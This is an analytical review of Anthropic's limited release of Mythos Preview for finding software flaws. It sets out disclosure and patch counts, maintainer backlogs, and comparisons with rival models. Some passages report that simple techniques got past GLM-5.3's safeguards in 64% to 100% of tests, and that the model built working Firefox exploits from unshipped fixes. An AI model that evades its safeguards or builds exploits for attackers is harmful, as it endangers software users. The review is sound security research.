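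Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, about as far as Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview's 22 in April. UK AISI and CAISI also ran it on ExploitBench, where it produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, followed in August. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu reported that the model beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, did worse than Western models on other security and programming tests, and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects. Fasano and colleagues judged it strong, like Mythos Preview, at building complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the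 time.

GLM-5.3 may not have equalled Mythos Preview. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI puts it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For August, that means January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. August is therefore the earliest date at which an open-weight model could have matched Mythos Preview, and a strict comparison might give a later one.

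| What could have ended the lead | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a public model with safeguards, gets similar scores | 30 April | 23 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with weak safeguards, builds complete exploits | Mid-August | About 19 weeks |

The last row matters most for Anthropic's argument, because the company was worried about attackers getting this capability without effective filters, but the first row matters more if GPT-5.5's filters were easy to bypass. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer that it knew of, including itself, had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level skills. If that was true of OpenAI, determined attackers may have had something close to Mythos Preview from the end of April. The statement is also in tension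 with Anthropic's release of Fable 5 a week later.

Flaws that defenders left open are now exposed to much stronger models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off finished the Zero Energy range in every completed run. That range is much harder than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it.

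### What defenders found

According to Anthropic, by 22 May most of the roughly 50 Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, for a combined total of more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

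Firefox offers the clearest comparison. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla discovered and repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The browser changed little between the two versions, and the comparison covers fixes as well as discoveries. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not account for the whole increase.

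Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had 23,019 candidate flaws, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and high or critical.

Maintainers gave even lower ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic did not say who had rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the partners mostly accepted the model's ratings, the number of serious flaws could be well below 10,000, though it would still be in the thousands.

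### From a candidate to an installed patch

A flaw in a company's own product can go straight to the engineers who will fix it. A flaw that Anthropic finds in an open-source project has further to travel:

1. The model reports a candidate, which joins a list for human review.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report.
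3. The maintainer receives the report, decides whether the flaw matters, writes a patch and tests it.
4. The maintainer releases the patch, and other projects that include the code take it up.
5. The people who run the software install the new version.

By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's dashboard tracks the first four steps. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The counts include flaws that other Claude models found, so they overstate what Mythos Preview achieved alone.

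| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Much of the delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws, about one in six of the total, and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of those. Some of the other 4,147 were probably duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic admits that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without outside review.

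Maintainers are the next bottleneck. Between May and November they received about 3,500 reports and released about 530 patches, so unpatched reports tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500. Some of those unpatched reports are false alarms or describe bugs that nobody intends to fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably counts only bugs that have been patched.

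By 22 May, Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's own code and proposes fixes, had been available for three weeks. Customers had used Opus 4.7 in it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over 20 times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard. Those vulnerabilities may have been easier or less serious, but company staff who could change the code themselves patched far more of them with the weaker public model.

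The last delay, between a fix and its installation, gives attackers the opening that Anthropic had warned about in April. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built attacks that worked on six recent Firefox releases. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Finding flaws faster can therefore put users at greater risk for a while, because every fix starts another such delay.

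### Counting the fixes: 217 or 629

The best-known criticism of Glasswing, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, uses a lower number. It counts only 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, the register of hashes that lets outsiders check the company's later disclosures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported this figure alongside another 4,866 flaws that maintainers had been told about.

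KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the review, found that both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic. The 629 figure counts every reported flaw for which a patch has appeared, and 217 counts ledger entries marked "fixed". The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November and concluded that fixing had stalled, but the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Garrity had noted in September that Anthropic updated the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain why it lags.

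VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the record look worse than it is because maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. The 629 patches amount to about 12% of the 5,087 reported findings, and many of those reports were recent. That is still low seven months after a programme promised to protect critical software. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its own products, but the backlog exists regardless of VulnCheck's commercial interest or its choice of figure.

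The criticism about the burden on maintainers is stronger. On 8 October, Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can ask to use, but they have to sort the results themselves. By 6 November, curl's maintainer, Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were awaiting a decision. Anthropic found that 94.2% of candidates were real flaws, but that rate covers only those reviewed by outside firms, so maintainers cannot assume it applies to unreviewed reports. Other projects may get more from the scanner than curl, which has already been checked unusually thoroughly.

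Delay also wastes some discoveries. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck reported that Aisle had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix first. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates. Some could be repeat discoveries by its own models, but others suggest that researchers with different tools were finding the same flaws.

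### What attackers used

Security researchers give publicly recorded vulnerabilities an identifier called a CVE. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. It knew of attackers exploiting two of the 442. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let someone without an account read a site's database.

More than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, which is low, but the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled.

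At a rate of 1.4%, about six of Anthropic's 442 CVEs would have been exploited, compared with the two that VulnCheck found. Garrity reads the low number as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. The number is equally consistent with maintainers having fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Chance could also explain much of the difference between two and six, since both numbers are small.

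The wider damage is hard to trace to any model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The wave came two months after the release of GLM-5.3, but the timing alone does not show that attackers or researchers had used that model, and disclosures also rise when defenders find and report more vulnerabilities.

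### Would an open release have been worse?

On the favourable reading, the restriction gave defenders about four months before an openly downloadable model could build complete exploits. Large suppliers used that time to find thousands of serious flaws, which they could patch with their own staff. Anthropic's ledger omits most of those fixes, so the published figures leave out the part of Glasswing that probably worked best.

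Critics can answer that a rival public model had similar skills within about three weeks, and that open-source maintainers received more reports than they could handle. By early September, after GLM-5.3 had appeared, maintainers had patched only 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Customers who used Opus 4.7 to fix their own code had also shown that much of the search for flaws did not need Mythos Preview.

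I think the restriction probably helped companies that could fix their own products, and helped open-source projects much less. I base this on how fast each group could act, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it sooner, but so would thousands of defenders outside Glasswing. Those defenders might have fixed more of their own flaws, or overwhelmed maintainers with even more reports. The result would also have depended on whether Anthropic added filters and how many customers its limited computing power could serve.

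Attacks that the head start prevented would leave no record, and comparing Glasswing's members with other companies would not settle whether it helped, because Anthropic did not choose the members at random. Researchers could still measure part of the benefit by running GLM-5.3 on the versions of important programs that were current in April. They could count the flaws it found that maintainers had patched by August and for which users had installed the fixes. They would then have to separate the patches that came from Glasswing from those that maintainers would have made anyway.
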